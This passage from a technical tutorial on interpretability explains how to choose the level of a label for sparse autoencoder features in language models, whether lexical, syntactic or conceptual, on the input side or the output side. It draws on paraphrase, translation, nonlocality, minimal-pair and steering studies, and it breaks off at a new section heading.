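Still, the counterexamples don't seem to be rare exceptions, since the activation thresholds were demanding and Gemini needed no more than two rounds for about 75% of the features. The results are good evidence against labeling these features simply "reasoning". They are weaker evidence that the features respond only to words, because "a writer planning the next step" would fit several of them and is arguably a concept. Ma and colleagues also allow that a feature may mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread across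 many features.

### Paraphrasing without the favourite words

A paraphrase is a useful test only if it removes the words that might be activating the feature. If the feature might be responding to "forever", rewriting "they promised to stay together forever" as "they vowed to be together forever" doesn't help, because both sentences contain that word. The labeller can use the concentration test's list of the tokens that most activate the feature to decide which words to exclude.

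Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use a simple measure of how well a feature survives, called feature sensitivity. Let $A_i(x) = 1$ if feature $i$ fires on text $x$, and let $x'$ be a paraphrase of $x$. Then:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x') = 1\right]$$

In words, this is the probability that the feature still fires after a paraphrase, averaged over the texts on which it fired originally.

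A feature can fail this test for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features and sets the others to zero. If a feature was barely in the top $k$ on the original text, a slight change to the text can move another feature above it. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by varying $k$ and the dictionary size. For fairly rare features, average sensitivity fell from 65% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made little difference. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

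Some of those dropouts may reflect real changes in meaning or wording, because weak firings also tend to be less related to a feature's main pattern. But a labeller using a TopK SAE should check the feature's score before the cutoff and give more weight to paraphrases of texts that activated it strongly. Otherwise, a conceptual feature could get a lexical label just because its score fell slightly below the cutoff.

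A person or a language model should also compare the paraphrase directly with the original to check that it has kept the meaning. Counting how many other features stay active is not a good way to check this. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that changes in the set of active features didn't match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed.

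### Measuring how much context a feature uses

Feature Nonlocality, or FNL, is an attempt to measure abstractness without writing any new text. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, start from the idea that a word detector needs only the word, while a more abstract feature draws on evidence from the surrounding text. They calculate FNL as follows:

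1. Find a token $T$ on which the feature fires strongly, and keep a window of 128 tokens ending there.
2. For each token $t$ in the window, calculate how sensitive the feature's activation $z_T$ is to a tiny change in that token's input vector $x_t$:

$$J_t = \left\| \frac{\partial z_T}{\partial x_t} \right\|^2$$

3. Divide each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}}$$

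4. Calculate the entropy of those shares in bits:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

5. Repeat for the feature's 32 strongest firings and take the average.

FNL is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token and 3 bits if it comes equally from eight. The maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored about 1 bit, one for relative clauses about 3, and one for expressions of uncertainty about 5.

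A feature's FNL ranking is fairly stable across different kinds of text in Gemma 2 2B, but it can change considerably in Llama 3 8B. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by FNL on Wikipedia articles, maths problems and Python code. In Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlations between these corpora were between 0.71 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Llama 3 8B, the average correlation was 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the layer, or 0.53 to 0.67 after correcting for measurement noise.

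To compare FNL with the injection test, Lin and colleagues reran the test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On the layer that Ma and colleagues had studied, their counts for the four classes were 46, 12, 21 and 21, almost the same as the original 46, 12, 19 and 23. Across four layers, features with higher FNL tended to respond less to inserted words, with correlations from −0.39 to −0.46. In a random pair of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher FNL 73 to 84% of the time.

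That accuracy is for telling apart the two extreme classes, leaving out the features in between. The class averages are also close, at 4.19 bits for token-driven features and 4.71 for context-dependent ones in the layer with the best result. FNL is useful for choosing which features to examine first, but labeling a single feature based on its score would be risky.

The correlation with the paraphrase test is weaker, at +0.27 for 96 features, and its sign needs care. The paper's introduction describes it as a correlation with false negatives, which are cases where a paraphrase switches the feature off. If that were right, features with higher FNL would survive paraphrasing less well, which is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues conclude. But the calculation actually uses a robustness score. It first measures how much activation remains after a change, relative to the activation on an unrelated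 text:

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{changed}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The score is the median $R$ for paraphrases minus the median $R$ for texts with the same tokens in shuffled order. A positive correlation is therefore in the expected direction.

However, a feature can have a high robustness score without surviving paraphrasing well. Suppose one feature keeps 40% of its activation after a paraphrase and none after shuffling, while another keeps 80% and 70%. The first scores 0.4 and the second 0.1, even though the second survives paraphrasing better. Features that use a lot of context may also be more sensitive to shuffling, which could produce some of the correlation by itself. Separate correlations for paraphrasing and shuffling would show how much.

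A feature can use a lot of context without being abstract. One that detects text written entirely in capitals might draw on dozens of tokens, even though it has nothing to do with meaning. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does represent a meaning, but it might need only the three words of the bridge's name. If those words mattered equally, its FNL would be about 1.6 bits.

Lin and colleagues describe two features about beauty, one that fires on the word and another that fires when the text describes a beautiful scene. In one of the similar pairs they measured, the feature labelled "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" had a median FNL of 5.09 bits, while the one labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes" had 1.44. The second may respond mainly to a word such as "could", in which case its label is at the wrong level. When a feature with low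 FNL has a conceptual label, the label is worth checking with near misses and paraphrases.

### Translation and pictures

Translation removes nearly all of the original wording, so it's a stronger test than most paraphrases. It works best with languages that use a different script or have unrelated words, since names and borrowed words often keep their spelling. The model also has to know the language well.

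There is good evidence that some features respond to meaning rather than to particular words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and they led to a shared representation of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

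Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn features that predict the outputs of parts of the model. Models trained without English had the same kind of shared structure, so it doesn't depend on English acting as a common language. Language-specific processing appeared in later layers, where a feature is more likely to fail a translation test.

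Failing that test doesn't prove that a feature is lexical. A feature could respond to every English expression of endless duration but to nothing in French. That feature would pass a paraphrase test, and "expressions of endless duration in English" would be a better label for it than "the word 'forever'".

Passing the test doesn't prove that a feature is conceptual either, because the feature could be tracking grammar. Anthropic mentions research on smaller models that found hints of grammatical mechanisms shared between languages. A feature for plural nouns might keep firing in Spanish or Russian, even though "plural nouns" is a syntactic label.

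Pictures avoid this problem because they have no grammar. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed both the translation test and the picture test, and in 2024 this was some of the clearest early evidence for a conceptual feature. Templeton and colleagues found that three other features, labeled "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "monuments and popular tourist attractions", also fired on relevant pictures. They chose all four for being easy to interpret, so these examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. The picture test also needs a model that accepts images and a concept someone can depict, so it is much easier to use for a bridge than for endless duration.

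## Recognising features that follow grammar

A feature for plural nouns fires on words like "dogs", "mortgages" and "prophets", which share a grammatical form but not a meaning. It can still look conceptual on several of these tests, because it has high token entropy from firing on thousands of different words, and it may keep firing in translation.

A syntactic label describes a feature that fires on a category, role or position, whatever word fills it. "Plural nouns" is a category, "subjects" is a role, and "a digit just before a closing bracket" is a position. The difference between a syntactic label and a list of words matters most for function words such as "the", "of" and "that". A feature that fires on several of them looks grammatical, but the lexical label "the words 'the', 'this' and 'that'" covers much of the same text as the syntactic label "determiners". To tell which label fits,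 a labeller needs a word that is only sometimes a determiner, such as "that", which is one in "she fed that dog" but not in "the dog that barked".

Topic is easier to rule out as the explanation for when a feature fires. A feature for plural nouns should fire in recipes, court rulings and football reports, but not on most of the words in each.

### Minimal pairs and the reverse test

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. For a syntactic label, the structure changes and the words stay as constant as possible. The reverse test keeps the structure and changes the words. Suppose an invented feature fires on "dogs" in "The dogs chased the cat". At least three labels fit, and they predict different results elsewhere:

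| Text | Token | "words ending in -s" | "plural nouns" | "plural subjects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs chased the cat" | dogs | fires | fires | fires |
| "The cat chased the dogs" | dogs | fires | fires | silent |
| "The children chased the cat" | children | silent | fires | fires |
| "The bus passed the cat" | bus | fires | silent | silent |
| "I saw the cat that the children chased" | children | silent | fires | fires |

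The first two texts are a minimal pair, with the same words in different grammatical roles. The third is the reverse test, using a plural that doesn't end in "s". The last text distinguishes a feature for plural subjects from one for plural nouns near the start of a sentence, since both would respond the same way to the other four.

A labeller needs both tests because a feature can combine a word with a role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares SAE features with such concepts, for example the word "actor" as a subject. A feature like that would pass the minimal-pair test but fail the reverse one.

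Some pairs can't work as tests, because these language models process each token using only that token and the text before it. "Dogs" has different roles in "I know the dogs well" and "I know the dogs bark", but any feature must have the same activation on "dogs" in both, since the preceding words are identical. The words that determine the structure have to come before the token where the feature is read, or be that token. "One sheep" and "two sheep" are a good pair for testing plurals, while "the sheep is" and "the sheep are" are useless if the feature is read at "sheep".

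A feature's place in the model also limits its possible labels. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so a feature computed before the first attention step depends only on its own token. It can't distinguish subjects from objects, which rules out the label "plural subjects" without a test.

One well-chosen pair of sentences isn't enough to show that a feature follows grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, warn that a pair such as "The child plays" and "The children play" can mix up number with other properties of the sentence. One of their plural features turned out to be mainly about people.

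### Singular and plural in real models

Much of the work on grammar in SAE features builds on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used sentence pairs that differed only in the subject's number, as in "The teacher" and "The teachers". The pairs had four structures, some with a phrase or clause between subject and verb. They looked for the features that most affected the model's choice of verb form.

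A node is a feature, or the SAE's leftover error, at one position in the sentence. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detected the subject's number, others detected the start of the intervening clause, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand for this structure had 86 nodes and explained only about a fifth of the behaviour. The advantage over neurons may also depend on the method. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites newer work in which circuits built from activations in the model's feed-forward layers were as sparse as those built from SAE features.

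Solinsky and Pakhomov returned to Pythia-70M with new SAEs. To find candidates, they compared each feature's activations on matched singular and plural texts using Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(z_{\text{plural}} > z_{\text{singular}}) - P(z_{\text{plural}} < z_{\text{singular}})$$

A feature's score is 1 if every plural activation is higher than every singular one, and 0 if neither tends to be higher. Features were kept if they scored above 0.7 or below −0.7. Without ties, a score of 0.7 means that the plural activation is higher in 85% of random pairs of one plural and one singular activation.

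Several of the plural-noun features they found also favoured particular subjects. One favoured people and organisations, another objects, and a third art, learning and religion. "Plural nouns for people and organisations" would therefore be a better label for the first than "plural nouns". Labels like this might also help distinguish some of the 101 features that experts labelled "plural nouns" in McCann's study.

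The lists of tokens that activate these features most strongly show how hard it can be to rule out the ending "-s" as the explanation. The list for people includes "men", "women" and "people", so that feature isn't just responding to the ending. But every token on the list for objects ends in "s". So does every token except "Music" on the list for art and religion, which includes the surnames "Davies" and "Richards". English has few irregular plurals for objects, so a labeller would have to deliberately test "teeth" and "feet", along with singular words such as "lens".

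Nearly all the number features found at the input of Pythia-70M and two larger models fired on plurals. The models seem to leave the singular mostly unmarked, as a default. A labeller who finds a plural feature shouldn't expect a matching singular one, and labelling the plural feature "grammatical number" would be misleading.

Another feature, in the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. After a plural subject, it was active on every word of the next clause. In "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", that includes "that", "out" and "looking", none of which is plural or a subject. Grammatical information can therefore spread well beyond a single token, although *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a word's grammatical gender as an example of information tied to one.

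A second feature in the same layer nearly got the wrong label. When Solinsky and Pakhomov forced it on at the end of phrases such as "The dogs that the cat sees", the model strongly favoured plural verbs, so the feature seemed to represent the number of "dogs". They then varied the number of each noun separately and found that the feature's normal activation tracked the number of the second noun, "cat" or "cats". Comparing two sentences in which both nouns changed from singular to plural could not have shown this.

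### Larger searches for grammatical features

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, applied the minimal-pair method to 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each one they built 50 sentences that contained it and 50 edited versions that didn't, and ran them all through Llama-3.1-8B. Let $Z^+ = 1$ if a feature is on for the original sentence and $Z^- = 1$ if it is on for the edited one, where "on" means reaching a threshold based on its median activation. They scored each feature in two ways:

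$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Z^+ = 1 \mid Z^- = 0) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(Z^- = 0 \mid Z^+ = 1)$$

PS, the probability of sufficiency, is how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on. PN, the probability of necessity, is how often removing it turns the feature off. For the selected features in English, PS averaged 0.79 and PN averaged 0.87 for syntax, compared with 0.73 and 0.80 for morphology, the internal structure of words. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same pairs were used to select and score the features.

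GPT-4o helped to decide which candidates really matched a phenomenon. Three linguists reviewed 290 of its decisions and agreed with 279.

One feature fired on all 80 sentences in a past-tense test and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". These results rule out the label "words with a suffix", but not "words ending in -ed". Irregular verbs such as "went" would test whether the feature depends on the "-ed" spelling, and phrases such as "has walked" would test whether it distinguishes the past tense from the past participle.

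Some of the edited sentences are also ungrammatical, although the instructions required grammatical ones. For example, "He was able to stabilize the situation" became "He was able to stable the situation". A feature that responded to grammatical English would do well on that pair even if it did not respond to suffixes.

Features for ungrammaticality itself have proved hard to find. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used a standard set of minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. In six models, they picked the features that fired more on the ungrammatical sentence of each pair and switched them off. If these features detected violations, switching them off should make the ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave the grammatical ones about the same, and have a clearly larger effect on the first group than on the second.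 Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions with statistical significance. Switching off most of the candidates affected grammatical and ungrammatical sentences alike, so "ungrammatical text" would have been the wrong label for them, even though they fired more on ungrammatical sentences.

The evidence that some features follow grammar across languages is stronger. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense from a model's activations, then found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were shared between languages. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages cut the classifiers' performance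 on Llama to 61%, close to chance, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%.

One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Gender is an unusually clean test because words for the same thing can have different genders in different languages. The word for "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French, so a feature for masculine nouns should fire on "Mond" but not on "lune", while a feature for the moon should fire on both.

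However, being on one of these lists doesn't settle a feature's label. The classifiers used activations summed over a whole sentence, so an influential feature could be responding to something else in the sentence. Masculine gender and singular number also shared about 41% of their features, and for some of those, "masculine singular" may be a better label than "masculine" or "singular" alone.

Jing and colleagues found less overlap between Chinese and English for morphology and syntax than for meaning. The difference may have more to do with Chinese than with grammatical features in general, since Chinese rarely marks number or tense on the word. Translation can test a syntactic label only if the target language marks that category.

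Whole parts of speech are usually too broad for a single feature. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from the SAE features active on it. They used Llama-3-8B and about 250,000 words of English. As a control, they retrained the classifiers after giving each word a random part of speech, because a classifier that only memorised words would do just as well on random labels. They concluded that memorisation did not explain the results.

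They then ranked the features for each category and counted how many it took for at least one to be active on 95% of the category's words. For a single feature, that percentage is the precision of a label such as "nouns". Categories generally needed groups of features rather than single ones, and the groups varied a lot in size.

Bondielli and colleagues took their activations from near the end of the model, which may affect the result. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked at features that fire very often and found structural ones in early layers, semantic ones in the middle and output-related ones at the end. A late feature that fires on adjectives might really be helping the model predict the noun that usually comes next.

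### Why automatic labels miss grammar

Language models tend to label a feature by what its highlighted words are about. The strongest tokens for the feature that favours people and organisations include "traders", "hunters", "manufacturers" and "legislators". The obvious label, "people and organisations", fits nearly every token on the list but omits that these words are plural. This mistake shows up only if someone tests singular words that fit the label, such as "trader" and "hunter".

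The feature that tracks a plural main subject is even harder to recognise. Its highlighted words could be almost anything, and they are linked by a noun several words earlier that may not be highlighted itself. A labelling model may well produce a label like "descriptive narrative text", which is far too broad, or just list the tokens, which will not match the words highlighted in the next sentence.

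A long list of words with unrelated meanings is a reason to look for a grammatical pattern before dismissing the feature as noise. The labeller can note the part of speech and grammatical role of each highlighted word and of the words before it. If a pattern appears, the labeller can test whether it holds by swapping in new nouns and verbs.

### When grammar carries meaning

Tense, negation and discourse markers don't fit neatly into one level. Jing and colleagues classify the past tense under both morphology and semantics, and the passive under both syntax and semantics. A labeller can often still separate form from meaning.

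In hypotheticals and storytelling, a verb's tense can differ from the time it refers to. In "I'd be happier tomorrow if she walked home", the past-tense verb "walked" refers to the future. In "So yesterday this man walks up to me", the present-tense verb "walks" refers to the past. If a feature fires on "walked" but not on "walks" in these sentences, it follows grammatical form, and "past-tense verbs, including hypothetical ones" would be a good label. If it fires on "walks" but not on "walked", that would support the label "events in the past".

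A feature that seems to respond to negation could represent at least three things. A feature for the word "not" should fire on "whether or not it rains", which doesn't deny anything. A feature for the concept of negation should fire on "failed to arrive" and "without a coat". A syntactic feature might fire on the part of a sentence where English allows words such as "any" and "ever", including the text after "not" or "hardly".

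When a feature responds to discourse markers, the choice is often between naming it after a word and naming it after the relation that word signals. One of Jing and colleagues' features fired on 76 of 80 sentences expressing a contrast, and on none of those expressing a sequence, a cause, a parallel or a condition. It doesn't respond to connecting words in general, but it could still be a feature for the word "but". Testing it on "everyone but Tom", which doesn't express that kind of contrast, and on "despite his money, he was miserable", which does, would help settle which name fits.

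## Naming a feature by its effect on the output

A feature in a late layer may fire on adjectives but help to predict the next noun. Its input side is what makes it fire, and its output side is what the model does as a result. Training an SAE doesn't force the two to match, and tests so far have mostly covered the input side.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it moves the model towards the concept of war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label alone, but together they suggest the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

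A feature's inputs and its effect on the output can also need labels at different levels of abstraction. A feature could fire on many different descriptions of a contrast but do little except promote the word "but". Its inputs would then need a conceptual label and its effect a lexical one.

### Reading the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues label the output side in two ways. The first, VocabProj, needs no text. At the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. VocabProj treats a feature's decoder direction $w_i$ as if it were that final vector:

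$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(w_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value. GPT-4o mini then receives the tokens whose average logits changed most. These changes include the effects of later layers, which VocabProj skips. Both methods work poorly for features that words don't easily express, such as those for a position in the text, so they don't suit many syntactic features.

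To compare these labels with the usual ones, which come from the strongest activating texts, the researchers used two tests:

- Input test: a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation.
- Output test: the model continues open-ended prompts while the feature is amplified, then does the same with two random features. A judge model picks the set of continuations that fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

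The table shows the percentage of labels that passed. The labels describe SAE features from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

| Label based on | Gemma 2 2B: input | Gemma 2 2B: output | Llama 3.1 8B: input | Llama 3.1 8B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 57 | 49 | 30 | 72 |
| VocabProj | 50 | 57 | 18 | 64 |
| TokenChange | 45 | 55 | 21 | 72 |
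| All three kinds of evidence, pooled | 67 | 65 | 36 | 71 |
| All three labels, joined together | 58 | 67 | 29 | 75 |

Combining the evidence clearly helped in Gemma. In Llama, the gain on the output test was small, and the usual labels beat VocabProj on that test, even though the paper describes output-based labels as better on it across all models.

Neither test is good for choosing a level. Sentences written for "the word 'forever'" and for "expressions of endless duration" would probably both contain "forever", so both labels could pass the input test. The comparison texts also aren't near misses.

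Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels by hand for 100 features where both the usual label and the VocabProj label had passed. In 41% of cases the two were similar, and in 23% they described complementary aspects of the feature. In another 23%, the promoted words represented a broader concept than the activating texts, and in 13% there was no clear relation. Their example of a broader concept is "birdwatching and ornithology", compared with "bird species and wildlife activities", though the two arguably describe the same topic.

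The words a feature promotes can also suggest inputs to test. If the texts that activate a feature most strongly all contain "forever" but the feature also promotes "eternal", it's worth testing "eternal" as an input. One experiment used 1,850 features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data. Prompts built from their output-based labels and promoted tokens activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers.

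Combining both sides also worked best for images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) amplified a feature while a model processed a blank white image, then asked the model what it saw. On their own, the resulting labels did worse on most measures than labels based on the images that activated the feature most strongly. But steering avoided the common mistake of naming something that merely appears in those images. For one feature, the images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of branches and berries, with no bird.

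### How the two sides change with depth

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an input score and an output score to each of 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma 2. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are among those 20. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes one of the 20 much more likely after a neutral prompt.

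Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

One early feature fires on "primary" and its decoder direction also points towards "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero, but amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

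A feature with an input score of zero can still have a clear input pattern. The score means that the feature fires on different words from the ones it promotes, which is also true of the feature for business and war.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read both sides from the weights alone. Comparing a feature's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings gives the tokens that should activate it, and comparing its decoder direction with the unembedding gives the tokens it promotes. They call a feature semantic if its tokens meet three criteria:

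- Levenshtein similarity: the top ten tokens have similar spellings.
- Cosine similarity: the model's embeddings of those ten tokens point in similar directions.
- Top-100 entropy: the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

For promoted tokens, each threshold is the median value in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, 24% of features passed all three in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B, and the rates were higher in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pass rate rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. For the tokens that activate a feature, the pass rate was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third.

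The pattern across layers is more informative than the percentages, because half the features in the layer used to set the threshold meet each criterion, whatever the model. If the three criteria were independent, 12.5% of that layer's features would meet all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would.

"Semantic" is also a misleading name for what the criteria measure. One passing feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", which share a meaning, but another promotes "ex", "exh" and "EXC", which share only letters. The spelling criterion favours "forever", "Forever" and "FOREVER" over "forever", "eternal" and "everlasting". Passing is therefore at least as consistent with a lexical label as with a conceptual one.

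Some features have effects that a list of promoted words can't describe. Liu and Deng found features that strongly influence which tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature did. Such a feature could have "directs attention to earlier names" as a good output label, even if it promotes no particular word.

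### Removing features for single words

A feature that fires on only one word is easy to label with that word, so it's a useful test of whether a label based on the input also describes the feature's effect on the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features one at a time wherever they fired and compared the change in the word's logit with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

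| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose word kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

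The drop was significant in 178 of 208 cases. A "similar rank" means the word's position in the same layer's ranking of likely tokens stayed within about twice its previous value. A similar rank suggests that other features compensated.

With GemmaScope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in the logit grew with depth, from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing an early feature did more to disrupt the layers after it.

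"Causally necessary" is a strong description of these results. Across all six models, the average drop was 0.52 for numbers but 0.06 for content nouns, which lowers the odds of the noun by about 6%. The method also selects features whose decoder directions point towards a word's embedding, so removing one could lower that word's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues tested for this by comparing the selected features with others of similar alignment, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine configurations.

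The comparison between SAE families is less clear because LlamaScope appears only with Llama-based models, so its high recovery rates could come from the models instead of the SAEs. Gemma 3 1B allows a fairer comparison because it has two SAE families, and they gave quite different results. Anyone who switches to another SAE should therefore test an output label again.

### Writing a label from the decoder direction

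SAEVerbalizer, the system from Meng and colleagues that labelled one feature "forever", adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and has the model describe it. The prompt is the same for every feature. At a chosen layer, the system changes the activation vector $h$ at several positions in the prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the original vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The layers up to that point stay fixed, and training adjusts the later layers until the model can turn the added direction into a label. Training uses up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that a judge model had rated as good.

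A judge model then checked whether labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. With the best version, which used layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52% of features that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement was 81% on a set of low-numbered features, which this SAE's training prioritizes. Without the extra training, agreement was under 3%.

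Agreement was lower in later layers and smaller models. With 12,000 training labels, it was 48% in layer 16 of the 27B model, 25% in layer 53 of the same model, and 4% in layer 22 of the 1B model.

These rates can't show that the labels are correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. If Neuronpedia's labels often describe a lexical feature as a concept, a system that does the same will score better than one that names the word. The decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the model, but the training labels describe what makes features fire, so the results aren't really output labels.

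### Whether steering can settle the level

Suppose that amplifying a feature makes a model write "wait" and reconsider its answer. The feature might only promote the word, in which case "doubt" would be the wrong label. Language models continue from their own text, and a change of mind often follows "wait", so promoting the word alone could produce real backtracking.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) studied a direction that causes backtracking. The direction was calculated by subtracting a model's overall average activations from its average activations shortly before backtracking, rather than taken from an SAE. Adding it to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made "wait" and "hmm" much more common. The direction didn't directly promote "wait" or "but", which counts against the simplest lexical explanation.

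The label "causes backtracking in this reasoning model" is well supported, but "represents doubt" goes beyond the evidence. The direction was present in a wide range of text and didn't reliably track backtracking. It didn't cause backtracking in the base model, even though it was derived from that model's activations. Adding random noise to the reasoning model also made "wait" more common, though by less than the direction did.

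Another test would be to stop the model from writing "wait" and similar words during steering. If it still reconsidered, the effect wouldn't depend on those words. Even then, a labeller would need to check whether the feature fires on doubt that doesn't lead to backtracking. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found features that both predict "wait" and affect how the model reasons, so some labels may need to include both.

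A feature's effect on the output can also depend on how strongly it is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 88% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature at one strength replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice, and doubling that strength left no disclaimers at all. Someone who tried only one setting could easily have chosen the wrong output label.

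Only a minority of the contemplative answers were fully coherent, though a similar switch in Gemma 2 2B was clean. A search of the study's 50 top-ranked Qwen features, including this one, found no other coherent switch, but at the strengths where one might appear, the model's text was already breaking down. It's worth trying several strengths, checking that the text still makes sense, and comparing the results with random directions that disturb the model equally.

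A lack of effect can be misleading too. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features one at a time, the model could still write recipes, but when they suppressed all three together, its recipes had placeholders where the content should have been.

### Which side to name first

For steering a model, the output label is the best place to start. Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective. Part of that gain comes from comparing their results with another team's published scores. The improvement was still worthwhile in their own rerun, where the overall steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

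Activation patterns are a much less reliable guide to a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour wasn't the best way to produce it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that the scores used to select features had the opposite sign to the measured steering effect in 21 to 50% of cases.

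Someone who wants to detect something should start with the input label. A monitor for discussions of war would do badly with the feature that promotes "war", because that feature fires mainly on business text. A feature used for detection only has to fire on the right inputs, even if amplifying it has no useful effect.

An explanation of a model's answer usually has to cover both why a feature fired and what that changed. A label such as "fires on business competition; promotes 'war'" distinguishes the two. If nobody has tested the feature's effect on the output, the label should describe only what makes it fire.

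## How the size of the dictionary changes the right label

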